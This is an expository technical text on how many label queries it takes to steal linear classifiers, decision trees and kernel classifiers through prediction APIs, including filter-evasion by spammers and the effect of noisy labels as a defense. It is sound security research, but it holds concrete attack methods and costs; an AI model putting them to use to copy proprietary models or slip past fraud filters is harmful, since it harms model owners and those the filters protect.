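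If a cap is centred at the north pole and θ is the angle from the pole to its edge, then discarding the height of every point flattens the northern hemisphere into a solid ball of radius 1 in d − 1 dimensions and the cap into a ball of radius sin θ. The flattened cap therefore has (sin θ)^(d−1) times the volume of the flattened hemisphere. The cap's share of the curved hemisphere is smaller still, because the surface gets steeper away from the pole, so flattening shrinks the outer parts most. Since the hemisphere is half of the sphere and sin θ is at most ε, a cap covers at most ½·ε^(d−1) of the sphere.

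Covering the sphere then requires 2^q · ½·ε^(d−1) ≥ 1, and so

q ≥ (d − 1)·log2(1/ε) + 1.

For d = 64 and ε = 0.0001 the right-hand side is 838.1, so the thief needs at least 839 labels. The plane-by-plane method is guaranteed to need at most 1.8 times that many.

This lower bound applies to almost every halfspace, whereas lower bounds for a whole class usually imply little about any particular model. With 800 labels, the caps cover at most 2^(800 − 838.1) of the sphere, so the thief succeeds on at most about three targets in a trillion. Choosing queries at random doesn't help, for the same reason as with finite classes. The thief can do better only with some prior knowledge of the weights, for instance that most of them are zero.

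### Nine hundred labels for 64 weights

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the free software library scikit-learn to train a linear classifier on images of handwritten digits, each represented by 64 numbers, and then stole the classifier using only the labels it returned. They needed 900 queries to get within 0.0001 of the true weights, which would cost $0.09 at Amazon's price. This is about 7% more queries than the minimum, so each label provided about 0.93 bits of information out of a possible one. If the classifier had returned probabilities, they could have recovered it with 65 queries by solving equations.

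The algorithm came from Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*. It approximates the version space by an ellipsoid and chooses a query that cuts the ellipsoid roughly in half across its longest axis. Every step involves an optimization problem, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported that their runs always finished in under two minutes. No proof guarantees the low query count. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues support it with experiments, including one with 25 inputs in which the algorithm reached an error of 0.0001 with less than 3% of the queries that uncertainty sampling needed. (Uncertainty sampling queries points on the boundary of the current best guess.)

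The 900-query run stopped when the copy came within 0.0001 of the true weights, which a real thief cannot check. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore also tried stopping when the copy had barely changed over the last several queries. With a window of 20 queries, the attack on the digits model stopped after 503 labels, at a distance of 0.0073 from the true weights.

| Distance reached (d = 64) | Minimum by counting caps | Measured by Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Guarantee for plane-by-plane search |
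|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0073 | 449 | 503 (stopped by the thief's own rule) | 1,134 |
| 0.001 | 629 | 700 | 1,260 |
| 0.0001 | 839 | 900 | 1,512 |

The measured counts stay between 7% and 12% above the minimum. Reducing the distance from 0.001 to 0.0001 took 200 more labels, while the formula for the minimum gives 209. The measured figures look rounded. A thief who knows d can therefore use the formula to set the number of labels in advance, with a margin of perhaps 15%, and ignore the stopping rule.

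The agreement depends on favourable conditions. The thief knew that the target was linear, the boundary passed through the origin, every label was true, and the server accepted any list of 64 real numbers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues caution that, as with thresholds, a small distance between copy and target often does not translate directly into accuracy on real data.

### Getting past a filter

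Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that these attacks did much better than an older method from Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek's 2005 paper, *Adversarial Learning*. On the digits model, the older method used 1,879 labels and ended at a distance of 0.665, an angle of about 39°. On a breast cancer data set, it used 940 labels (970 according to another passage of the same paper) and ended at 0.162, while the ellipsoid method needed 400 to get within 0.0001. The number of queries Lowd and Meek's method needs grows as d·log(1/(aε)), where a is the size of the smallest weight after scaling w to length 1. An input with a weight near zero therefore makes the search longer, even though it has almost no effect on the distance between the two weight vectors.

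Lowd and Meek instead studied an adversary, such as a spammer, who wants a message to pass the filter with as little change as possible and doesn't need a copy of the filter. This can take far fewer labels than copying the filter. Suppose a filter rejects a message described by 64 numbers, and a unit of change counts equally in each of them. A total change of T units moves the filter's score by at most T times the largest weight, so the spammer can get the message through with the smallest total change by altering only the number with the largest weight.

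The spammer can go through the 64 numbers in random order, keeping track of the smallest single change that has worked so far. Each new number takes two queries, one with the number raised by slightly less than that amount and one with it lowered by the same amount. If the filter rejects both messages, the spammer moves on to the next number. If it accepts one, the spammer uses binary search to find the smallest change to this number that works. When that change is between 1 and 1,000 units, the search takes ten queries to find it to within 1%. The spammer needs about 4.7 of these searches on average (the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64), so the whole attack takes about 128 + 47 = 175 queries.

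A copy accurate to 0.0001 takes at least 839 label queries. The spammer learns one weight fairly well relative to the filter's score for this message, but little about the others except that they are no larger. A different message is at a different distance from the boundary, and the best number to change depends on how hard each one is to change. A thief with a full copy can work out the easiest change to any message, however hard each number is to change, without querying the filter again.

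### When one label is rare

Most linear classifiers in use add a constant to the weighted sum, so the boundary doesn't pass through the origin and one label can be much rarer than the other. Let p be the share of natural inputs with the rarer label. Suppose a fraud filter takes 64 inputs that each follow a standard bell curve (Gaussian distribution) and flags one transaction in 1,000, so p = 0.001. Its boundary is then 3.09 units from the origin, while typical transactions lie about 8 units from the origin in all directions. The error ε is now the share of transactions that the copy mislabels.

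Finding a first flagged transaction is the single-positive-point problem from the previous section. If the filter's direction is random, each query 8 units from the origin has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling on the flagged side, so after 500 queries there is at least a 50% chance that the thief has found no flagged transaction.

The thief can avoid this problem by querying points that no real transaction would produce. The thief picks a random direction and queries the two opposite points 250 units from the origin along it. One of them is on the flagged side unless the direction is almost parallel to the boundary, and in 64 dimensions the chance of success is about 92%. The line between the two points then crosses the boundary, and 19 more labels locate the crossing to within 0.001. The thief treats the crossing as the new origin and searches plane by plane as before, using queries far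 enough away that an error of 0.001 in the origin has little effect. The offset adds about 21 labels to the total.

This trick works only if the labels are right far away from the data. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) points out that even slight noise makes it fail. A server could give meaningless labels to every point 250 units out and still be right on practically all real transactions. The paper therefore counts queries for Gaussian inputs when labels may deviate from the best halfspace, and proves that on the order of min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε) queries are enough, up to further logarithmic factors (polylog means a power of the logarithm). The first term covers the search for one input with the rare label. It is a minimum because a thief who tolerates an error of p or more can output a classifier that always gives the common label.

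For the fraud filter with ε = 0.0005, 1/p is 1,000 and d·log2(1/ε) is about 700. The thief would need about 1,700 labels if the hidden constants and the power of the logarithm were all 1. Neither assumption is known to be true, so these figures show only how the two parts compare. A thief who already has a few examples of flagged transactions can skip most of the 1/p part, and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a small number of random flagged examples is enough for this.

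For a pool-based learner, the two parts multiply. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a learner who can only request labels for inputs in a random pool of size m needs on the order of d/(p·log m) labels, up to logarithmic factors, to reduce the error to p/2. Learning from random labelled examples takes on the order of d/ε, so choosing which inputs to label from a pool of realistic size saves few labels. For the fraud filter, d/p is 64,000, and dividing by the natural logarithm of a million gives about 4,600.

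The reason is that random points in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. In the plane, the thief could use one flagged transaction to find others nearby. In 64 dimensions, no other transaction in the pool is close enough for that to work, and finding the next flagged one takes almost another 1,000 labels. The thief needs about d flagged transactions before their average points roughly in the direction of w. To prove this, Diakonikolas and colleagues had to show that the many inputs labelled 0 along the way do not help either. They represent the learner as a decision tree, in which at most (e·r/k)^k paths find k flagged inputs in r queries. A random filter flags all k inputs in a given nearly perpendicular set with probability roughly p^k, so the learner is unlikely to succeed on any path unless r is close to k/p.

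### Any set of points

The guarantees so far apply to distances between weights or to inputs with a Gaussian distribution. Real data may cluster differently, and a thief who wants high fidelity needs the right labels for those inputs in particular. Computer scientists have studied this problem for more than 35 years as point location. Given n points and a hidden hyperplane, the task is to find which side each point lies on, using queries anywhere in the space. A hyperplane can split n points in d dimensions in on the order of n^d ways, so the task takes at least on the order of d·log n queries.

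*Point Location and Active Learning* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that comes within a factor of log²d of this minimum. It labels all n points with probability at least 1 − δ using O(d·log²d·log(n/δ)) queries, where the best earlier method took about d²·log n. The algorithm starts from a reference point r whose label it knows. For another point v, the label of v − αr shows whether the weighted sum of v is more than α times that of r, so a binary search over α finds the ratio of the two sums. The ratios for d perpendicular directions determine the approximate ratio for any of the n points, and the sign of that ratio, together with r's label, gives the point's label.

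The approximation fails for points so close to the boundary that the sign is uncertain. Stretching or shearing the whole space, boundary included, does not change which side of the boundary a point is on, so Hopkins and colleagues choose a transformation that spreads the points about equally in all directions. This puts a fair share of them well away from the boundary. If the target's weight vector then has almost no component in most directions, the algorithm detects this and measures only the remaining k directions. It labels about k/d of the points with about k queries (up to logarithmic factors), then repeats on the rest.

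The result extends to any distribution of inputs. As in the halving argument of Wang and Dughmi, the thief draws a large enough random sample, labels all of it (here by point location) and outputs a halfspace that fits the labels. For d = 64 and ε = 0.001, the sample size n is very roughly 640,000, and d·log2 n is about 1,230. Hopkins and colleagues prove that O(d·log²d·log(d/(εδ))) queries suffice, a nearly optimal rate that earlier algorithms had reached only in experiments. Because log²d is 36 when d = 64, the theorem is more informative about how the number of queries grows than about the number needed for a classifier of this size.

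If each of the d inputs can take only k different values, the thief can aim for a copy that agrees with the target on all k^d possible combinations. The number of halfspaces that label these combinations differently is at most on the order of k^(d²), so the minimum number of queries is at most on the order of d²·log2 k. For five inputs with 256 values each, this is about 200. With n = k^d, the point-location algorithm comes within a factor of log²d of d²·log2 k, but it has to query points between the permitted values. If the server accepts only whole numbers, the thief has to find the boundary by testing the grid points next to it. In 1998, Valery Shevchenko and Nikolai Zolotykh proved that for a fixed number of inputs, the number of queries needed then grows at least as fast as (log k)^(d−2). With five inputs, doubling the number of digits in each input multiplies this lower bound by eight,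 while d²·log2 k only doubles.

### Queries from a pool

A stricter server might accept only inputs that look natural, which the queries in these attacks do not. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the queries from two algorithms with the training data on three data sets, using a standard statistical test for a difference in averages, and found a difference every time. They note, however, that honest customers may also send unusual inputs. To pass such a check, a thief has to choose from a pool of natural inputs, and the number of labels needed then depends on what the thief knows about the weights and on how the data are distributed.

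With no knowledge of either, a pool of n points can require on the order of n labels, as in the example of points on a circle. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* that the number of labels needed is proportional to D + log n when w is known to be one of D given directions. The most familiar case is the decision stump, which compares a single input with a threshold, so that w lies along one of the d axes. A separate binary search along each axis would take on the order of d·log n labels. Black and colleagues search all the orderings of the points at the same time, which takes on the order of d + log n. For 64 inputs and a million points, d·log n is about 1,280 and d + log n is about 84.

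The term D is unavoidable. Suppose there are d points, each with a 1 in a different input and zeros elsewhere, and the stump outputs 1 if one particular input is above ½. Exactly one point gets the label 1, so this is the single-positive-point problem again.

Assumptions about the data can also be enough, even if the learner knows nothing about w. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) gives two conditions for halfspaces through the origin, both of which concern only the directions in which inputs lie. No hyperplane through the origin may contain a positive share of the inputs, and every range of directions, taken together with its mirror image, must have a positive probability, however small. Under these conditions, a pool-based learner needs O(d·log³d·log(d/(εδ))) labels, regardless of the shape of the distribution.

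The learner runs a version of the point-location algorithm of Hopkins and colleagues. When the algorithm needs the label of a point, the learner waits for a natural input in almost the same or almost the opposite direction and uses its label, reversing it in the second case. This label may be wrong if the natural input lies just across the boundary. Sharma therefore first uses unlabelled data to find how close natural inputs are likely to come to any hyperplane, and modifies the algorithm to tolerate wrong answers for queries very near the boundary.

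This saves labels but requires an enormous number of unlabelled inputs. If inputs are spread evenly over all directions in 64 dimensions, the bound on caps above implies that the chance of one falling within 0.1 radians (about 6°) of a wanted direction or its opposite is at most 10^−63. Better methods for evenly spread inputs request labels for inputs close to the current estimate of the boundary, wherever along it they fall. These methods need only about d/ε unlabelled inputs, but they rely on the regular shape of the distribution.

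Sharma also shows that a general result needs both conditions. Suppose the natural inputs cluster tightly around m points on the curve (t, t², 1). The target is either one of m halfspaces, each of which outputs 0 at just one of the points, or a halfspace that outputs 1 at all of them. A pool-based learner has to test the clusters individually and needs at least m/2 labels. A thief who can query points far from the curve can learn whether the point labeled 0 is to the left or right of any chosen position, and so needs at most 1 + ⌈log₂ m⌉ labels. For m = 1,000, that is at most 11 labels instead of at least 500. This data set breaks the second condition because most directions never occur in it.

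Halfspaces with an offset behave in the same way if the data can fall anywhere and no hyperplane holds a positive share of them, as with Gaussian data. This is consistent with the lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues because their bound contains log m, which becomes significant once the pool is exponentially large. Sharma calculates that, in the cases Diakonikolas and colleagues constructed, a learner that uses only the small number of labels must inspect a number of unlabelled inputs exponential in 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is more than anyone could collect at ε = 0.001.

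Limiting the pool therefore makes the label count high again. For any number of unlabelled inputs fixed in advance, Sharma constructs a distribution that satisfies both conditions and still forces the learner to request at least 1/(10ε) labels. A learner who knows that the data come from a well-behaved family may need fewer, depending on how heavy the tails of its distributions are. Sharma measures this by a number s, which is 0 for families that include the Gaussian and negative for heavier tails. For 64 inputs and halfspaces through the mean, a number of labels polynomial in log(1/ε) is enough if s is above −1/65, and the count is of order 1/ε if s is −1/64 or less. Between these two values, which differ by about 0.0002, the count grows as ε^(−62/64), up to logarithmic factors.

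## How many label queries do decision trees and kernel classifiers need?

A decision tree applies a chain of simple tests to an input, such as whether an applicant already has an account, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. A kernel classifier compares the input with stored training examples and can have a curved boundary. The linear classifier's count of about d·log2(1/ε) labels applies to neither. For trees with yes-or-no inputs, there is a label-only algorithm with a proven but high query count. For the most common kernel classifiers, query counts come only from experiments.

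### Finding the parities in a tree

Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published the algorithm in *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum* (1993). Suppose the target f has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and write label 0 as +1 and label 1 as −1. For any set S of inputs, the parity of S is +1 if an even number of the inputs in S equal 1, and −1 otherwise. The correlation of f with this parity is the average of their product over all 2^n possible inputs. Multiplying each parity by its correlation and summing over all sets S gives f exactly, so a thief who knows all the correlations has the classifier. The squares of the correlations add up to 1.

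A decision tree on four inputs that outputs x2 if x1 = 0 and x3 if x1 = 1 has correlation ½ with the parities of {2}, {1,2} and {3}, −½ with the parity of {1,3}, and zero with the other twelve parities. The tree is the sum of the parities weighted by these correlations. When x1 = 0, the terms for {3} and {1,3} cancel and the other two add up to the parity of {2}. When x1 = 1, the terms for {2} and {1,2} cancel and the other two add up to the parity of {3}.

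A small tree can't have many large correlations. The indicator that an input reaches a given leaf at depth k is a product of k factors (1 ± parity)/2, one per test. Multiplying them out gives 2^k parities with weights of ±1/2^k, whose absolute values add up to 1. For a tree with m leaves, the absolute correlations therefore add up to at most m. The thief can ignore every correlation smaller than ε/m and use the sign of the remaining sum as the copy. Wherever the copy is wrong, the remaining sum differs from the true label by at least 1, so the share of wrong labels is at most the sum of the squares of the ignored correlations. That sum is at most (ε/m)·m = ε.

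The thief still has to find the large correlations among 2^n candidates, one for each set of inputs. The algorithm divides the sets into those that contain input 1 and those that don't, then divides each group by input 2, and so on. It drops any group whose squared correlations have a sum too small for any one of the correlations to be large.

To estimate a group's total after k divisions, the thief picks random values for the last n − k inputs and two independent random settings of the first k, which gives two queries. The thief multiplies the two labels, then multiplies the result by the group's parity on each of the two settings. The average of this product over many pairs estimates the group's total. Both queries have the same last n − k inputs, so any parity on those inputs appears twice and cancels out, while the cross terms between different sets average to zero.

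In the example, take the group of all sets containing input 1, and suppose the random values of x2, x3 and x4 are 0, 1 and 0. If the two draws for x1 are equal, the product is 1. If they differ, the labels are +1 and −1 and the parities multiply to −1, so the product is again 1. If x2, x3 and x4 are all 0, two different draws give −1. Pairs with different draws average to zero, and pairs with equal draws always give 1. Both kinds of pair are equally likely, so the group's total is ½, which equals (½)² + (−½)².

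The sets without input 1 also total ½. Splitting the sets by whether they contain input 2 gives four groups that total ¼ each. Splitting again by input 3 gives eight groups, of which four total zero and are dropped, and the same happens with input 4. The search so far takes 22 estimates, more than the 16 correlations. But each further unused input adds only eight estimates, while it doubles the number of correlations. With 64 inputs, the search takes 502 estimates instead of 2^64.

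The squares add up to 1, so at most about (m/ε)² groups can remain at any stage. Estimating a group's total to within about (ε/m)² takes on the order of (m/ε)^4 pairs, and all groups at a stage can share them. The whole search therefore takes on the order of n·(m/ε)^4 queries, up to logarithmic factors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues state the query bound as polynomial in n, m, 1/ε and log(1/δ), and use it to give an extraction attack with confidence 1 − δ.

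A polynomial number of queries can still be large. In a tree of depth 3, every correlation is a multiple of ¼, so a thief who finds all the nonzero ones has an exact copy. With 64 input variables and a 95% chance of success, a standard bound on sampling error gives about 46,000 queries per stage and three million in all, which would cost $300 at Amazon's 2016 price. But there are at most 2^50 such trees, and any two that differ disagree on at least 1/64 of all possible inputs, so about 2,400 random labels are enough to rule out every tree but the right one with the same 95% chance.

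The extra labels save computing time. According to *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026), an algorithm from 1989 finds a tree of size s that fits random examples in time n^O(log s), which is manageable for eight leaves but not for thousands. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound of n^Ω(log n) for trees of polynomial size when the learner sees only averages over random examples. Chosen queries avoid this bound because they can include pairs of examples that agree on all but the first few inputs, and such pairs almost never occur in random examples.

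The copy is a weighted vote of parities, and a thief who wants to read the target's rules would prefer a tree. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* reports proofs that no polynomial-time algorithm can always produce an accurate tree of size polynomial in s, even with membership queries. (Such results rest on standard assumptions about which problems are hard.)

The guarantee also weights all 2^n inputs equally. The fraud filter that flags one exact combination of 20 fields is a tree with 21 leaves. For ε = 0.01, the algorithm returns a copy that never flags anything, which is useless to a fraudster. An exact copy can take about a million queries. This is why Tramèr and colleagues describe the number of queries as polynomial in 2 to the power of the tree's depth, which for a long thin tree is exponential in the number of leaves.

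### When the service reveals the leaf

Stealing a tree takes far fewer queries if each answer also identifies the leaf that the input reached. Tramèr and colleagues start from a random input and change one feature at a time. If the leaf stays the same, that feature doesn't matter on the current path, at least at the values tried. If the leaf changes, the tree tests that feature, and the new input has reached another leaf to explore. For a numerical feature, a binary search finds the threshold. For a tree with m leaves and d yes-or-no inputs, the number of queries is of order m·d. With eight leaves and 64 inputs, that is a little over 500 instead of three million.

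They tested this on public trees from BigML, a company that let its users sell predictions. BigML returned a confidence score with each label, and the attack used the pair to identify the leaf. A tree with 318 leaves, all with different identifiers, took 101,057 queries to copy exactly. When the attacker could also leave features blank, which reveals the tree from the root downwards, it took 29,609. Another tree had 193 leaves but only 28 identifiers, so the attack missed every test that separated two leaves with the same identifier. Without blank features, the copy agreed with the target on 92% of the test inputs. If a service returns only hard labels for two classes, the attacker has only two identifiers.

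If every leaf has a different label, a point's label identifies its leaf. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a fixed number of such leaves, a learner can label all n points in a pool with on the order of d + log n queries, as for a decision stump. The root test divides the labels into two groups. A learner that knew the groups could treat the root as a stump and find it with the earlier method. Because the learner doesn't know them, it tries every possible division of the labels and repeats the procedure on each group.

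To check a guess that all points in a group share a label, the learner queries the points with the smallest and largest value of each feature, which is at most 2d points for d features. Each leaf is a box, so a leaf that contains these points contains the whole group. The bound grows exponentially with the number of leaves because of the number of ways to divide the points into groups that the learner must try.

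The check fails when two leaves can have the same label, because a small box with a different label could lie between the extreme points. Black and colleagues note that trees with only two labels can require a number of queries proportional to n.

### Copying trees in practice

Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to steal decision trees from labels alone. They expected that training a new tree on the target's answers would work badly, because the usual training algorithms choose one test at a time and never revise their choices. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried it with importance weighted active learning. For each random input, this method compares the best tree so far with the best tree that gives the input a different label. If both fit the earlier answers about equally well, the thief queries the input. Otherwise the thief queries it only with some probability, and gives the answer more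 weight to make up for the skipped inputs.

| Data set | Queries with leaf identifiers | Queries with labels only | Accuracy of target | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| GSS (happiness survey) | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Iris (flowers) | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Steak survey | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |

On the two large data sets, the label-only attack needed about 13 times as many queries as the attack that used leaf identifiers. The phrase "comparable extraction efficiency" in the paper's introduction is accurate only for the small data sets.

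The table also doesn't show how often the copy and the target agree. On the steak survey, the copy is 21 points more accurate than the target, so if both figures refer to the same test inputs, the two disagree on at least 21% of them. The method has a proven label count when inputs come from the natural distribution, but the attack used uniformly drawn inputs, so that guarantee doesn't cover it.

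There has been little work since then on label-only attacks against trees. *BarkBeetle* (2025) and *TrEEStealer* (2026) each count only three earlier studies of tree extraction, and their attacks rely on hardware faults and on information leaking from the processor. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, copy trees and random forests exactly, with far fewer queries than the leaf-identifier attack. But their attack needs the service to answer each query with the nearest input that gets a different label, which gives far more information than one bit.

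### Straight boundaries in a space of features

A kernel classifier labels an input x by the sign of the score β + Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), where the xᵢ are stored training examples called support vectors and K measures how similar two inputs are. For many choices of K, this is the same as turning x into a longer list of features φ(x) and applying a linear classifier to them. The quadratic kernel (x·x′ + 1)², for instance, gives a feature for each coordinate of x, each square and each product of two different coordinates. With 64 coordinates, that makes d = 2,144 features besides the constant, so d·log2(1/ε) is about 28,500 labels for ε = 0.0001.

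Tramèr and colleagues proposed stealing kernel classifiers by running Lowd and Meek's linear attack on the features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out that this attack may need the label of a feature list that no input produces, so it is sound only if every query corresponds to a real input.

When a thief can query only real inputs, and not every point in feature space, the number of labels needed can grow much faster as the allowed error shrinks. Suppose the input x is a number between 0 and 1, the features are x and x², and the classifier outputs 1 when (x − a)(b − x) is positive, that is, when x is between a and b. The boundary is a straight line in the plane of the two features, and a thief who could query any point in the plane would find it with a few dozen labels. But real inputs all lie on the curve where the second feature is the square of the first. A thief limited to that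 curve has to find the interval between a and b, which takes at least 998 queries for an error of 0.001.

The most popular kernel, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²). It has infinitely many features, so the linear bound is infinite. An RBF classifier with enough support vectors can label any finite set of points in any way. Without a limit on the number of support vectors, its VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no finite number of labels is enough for every target and every distribution of inputs.

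### Retraining a copy

A thief who has no formula to invert or boundary to search can still query inputs and train a model on the answers. Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways to choose the inputs: uniformly at random, by line search for points near the target's boundary, and adaptively. The adaptive method trains a copy on random inputs, queries points near the copy's own boundary, retrains and repeats. They set the query budget to a multiple of the number of parameters, from 0.5 to 100 for linear classifiers.

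| Target | Parameters counted | Labels per parameter | Average number of labels | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | d + 1 | about 20 | 827 | over 99% |
| Linear, c classes | c(d + 1) | 100 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | all weights | 100 | 108,200 | 99.2% on test data, 98.2% on uniform inputs |
| RBF kernel | d + 1 | about 50 | 2,050 | over 99% |

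The adaptive strategy was best on the kernel classifiers. It was also best on the two-class linear classifiers at small budgets, but Lowd and Meek's method was the most efficient on these once there were enough queries for a full line search along each input, about 2,050 on average. The RBF row understates the size of the target because d + 1 leaves out the support vectors. On the neural networks, neither line search nor adaptive queries were much better than random ones. When the service also returned probabilities, 5,410 queries on average gave over 99.9% agreement with the same networks.

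Chandrasekaran and colleagues changed the adaptive strategy for RBF classifiers. In each round their thief generates many random points, scores them on the local copy, queries only the one closest to the copy's boundary and retrains. Scoring points locally uses no queries, whereas a line search uses one at every step. They report 5 to 224 times fewer queries than adaptive retraining.

| Data set | Queries, adaptive retraining | Queries, modified version | Test accuracy, before and after |
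|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 1,001 | 98.5% → 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 119 | 99.3% → 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 48 | 97.0% → 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 166 | 98.5% → 94.8% |

On three of the four data sets, the copy lost 2.9 to 4 points of accuracy, so part of the saving comes from accepting a less accurate copy. The factor of over 200 comes entirely from the Adult data, where 48 labels were enough even though the version Tramèr and colleagues used has 108 features. Most of those test inputs were probably easy to label, and a thief can't count on that with another target.

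None of the retraining attacks on kernel classifiers comes with a guarantee. If a class has finite VC dimension, the general bound for random examples applies to a thief who queries random inputs and finds a model in the class that fits every answer. That bound doesn't cover RBF classifiers, so the only evidence that 2,050 labels are enough is that they were enough for the classifiers tested.

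## How much do wrong labels and query limits add to the cost?

The counts so far assume that every label is true and that the thief can get as many labels as the method needs. A model owner can deliberately return some false labels or refuse to answer a customer after a fixed number of queries. Both defenses also hurt honest customers, so the owner needs to know how much harder they make the theft.

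### Random flips and majority votes

Suppose the server flips each label with probability ρ, independently of the input and of every other flip. If ρ = 0.1, the ten-query binary search for a threshold receives ten correct labels only 35% of the time. The thief can send each query several times and use the most frequent answer. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time with three copies of a query, 0.9% with five and 0.3% with seven. With seven copies, the search takes 70 queries, and all ten majorities are correct with probability at least 97%.

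Proposition 1 of Chandrasekaran and colleagues extends this to any learner that uses membership queries. Suppose the learner needs q true labels to succeed with probability 1 − δ. The thief runs it and sends each of its queries r times. By a Chernoff bound, a majority of r answers is false with probability at most e^(−r(1−2ρ)²/8). The chance that any of the q majorities is false is at most q times as large, and r = 8·ln(q/δ)/(1−2ρ)² reduces it to δ. The total is

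8/(1−2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries. The attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, because either the votes or the learner itself may fail.

For the digits classifier with 64 weights, q was 900 without noise. If the server flips 40% of its labels and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 200 and the logarithm is 9.8, so the thief repeats each query 1,960 times. That makes about 1.76 million queries, which cost $176 at Amazon's 2016 price. The proof overestimates the number of repeats needed. Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound on the same vote, with a 2 in place of the 8, and an exact calculation shows that about 370 repeats are enough, for a total of about 330,000 queries.

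Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed far fewer queries in their measurements. At a flip rate of 40%, they came within 0.0001 of the true weights after 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65. That is about 40 times the 900 queries used by the ellipsoid method, but the two counts come from different algorithms, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the plane-by-plane search of Chen and colleagues.

### Where the saving comes from

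With majority voting, the thief becomes almost certain of each answer before asking the next question. The search by Chen and colleagues instead updates probabilities after every answer. In each plane, it keeps a probability for every possible direction of the weights, and these start out equal. It chooses a query for which half of the total probability predicts the label 1 and half predicts 0. After the answer, it multiplies the probability of every direction that agrees by 2(1 − ρ) and of every direction that disagrees by 2ρ. At a flip rate of ρ = 40%, these factors are 1.2 and 0.8. A false answer moves the search the wrong way, but later answers bring it back. When ρ = 0, the factors are 2 and 0, which is ordinary binary search.

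This method takes on the order of log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) queries to find the direction in one plane to within ε with probability 1 − δ. Repeating every query instead takes on the order of log(1/ε)·(log log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)), because each step of the search needs its own safety margin. Chen and colleagues' proven guarantee comes to roughly 70,000 queries for the digits classifier at a flip rate of 40%, about twice the measured number. Their algorithm needs to know ρ in advance, and its computing time grows with the square of the number of queries in each plane. It took between one and 20 minutes in tests by Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

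Information theory shows that little room is left for improvement. A label that is false with probability ρ carries at most 1 − H(ρ) bits of information, where H(ρ) = ρ·log2(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ)·log2(1/(1 − ρ)). Choosing queries based on earlier answers does not raise this limit. Dividing the noise-free minimum number of queries for 64 weights and a distance of 0.0001 by 1 − H(ρ) gives approximately the fewest queries a thief needs to succeed reliably.

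| Labels flipped | Bits per label, at most | Minimum number of queries | Queries by Proposition 1 (q = 900, δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 912 | 73,000 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1,580 | 110,000 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3,010 | 196,000 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 28,900 | 1,760,000 |

The measured 36,546 queries are about 27% above the minimum. The vote uses 1,960 answers to obtain one bit, although those answers could carry up to 57 bits.

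Flipping labels at random gives the owner little protection relative to the harm it does to honest customers. A server that flips one label in ten gives those customers a wrong answer 10% of the time and multiplies the minimum number of queries a thief needs by 1.9. At 40%, the service is nearly useless, and a thief can still copy the model for less than four dollars.

### Answers that never change

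A majority vote over repeated queries works only if each repeat gets a fresh random flip. A server can prevent this without storing anything by computing the flip from the input and a secret key, so the same input always gets the same label. At a flip rate of 40%, the majority label is then wrong with probability 0.4, whether the thief sends the query once or 1,960 times.

Some thieves can get around fixed answers by changing the input without changing its true label. When the boundary of a linear classifier passes through the origin, the inputs x, 2x and 3x all have the same true label, but a keyed flip treats them as three separate inputs. The server can rescale every input to length 1 before computing the flip, but the thief can then move x by a tiny amount. The search of Chen and colleagues almost never queries the same point twice, so fixed flips affect it much as independent flips would,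 although the proof assumes independent flips.

This stops working when the inputs are coarse, such as a few numbers with 256 possible values each, because the thief runs out of nearby points to query. The server's answers then form one fixed function that differs from the original classifier on many scattered inputs, and no linear classifier matches all the answers.

### Labels that no function in the class fits

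The same problem arises without deliberate noise if the thief assumes a linear classifier and the server uses a decision tree. Let ν be the share of natural inputs on which even the best function in the thief's assumed class disagrees with the server's labels. The thief can't expect an error below ν, so theorists count the labels needed to reach ν + ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the bounds from Steve Hanneke's 2014 survey of active learning. For a class of VC dimension d and up to logarithmic factors, a learner can reach this error with on the order of d(ν + ε)/ε² randomly drawn labelled examples, and no method that relies on random examples does better on every distribution. A learner who chooses which natural inputs to label needs at least on the order of dν²/ε² labels.

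The 1/ε² comes from inputs whose labels are nearly random. Suppose d groups of inputs together make up a share 2ν of the natural inputs, and the class contains a function for every way of labeling the groups. In each group, the server returns the label 1 with probability either ½ + γ or ½ − γ. The best function is wrong on slightly less than half of these inputs, so its error is just under ν. A copy that picks the wrong label for every group has an error 4νγ higher. To keep the excess below ε, the thief must detect a bias of about γ = ε/(4ν), which takes on the order of 1/γ², or ν²/ε², labels per group. A thief who receives random examples needs more labels because only a share 2ν of the examples fall in the groups.

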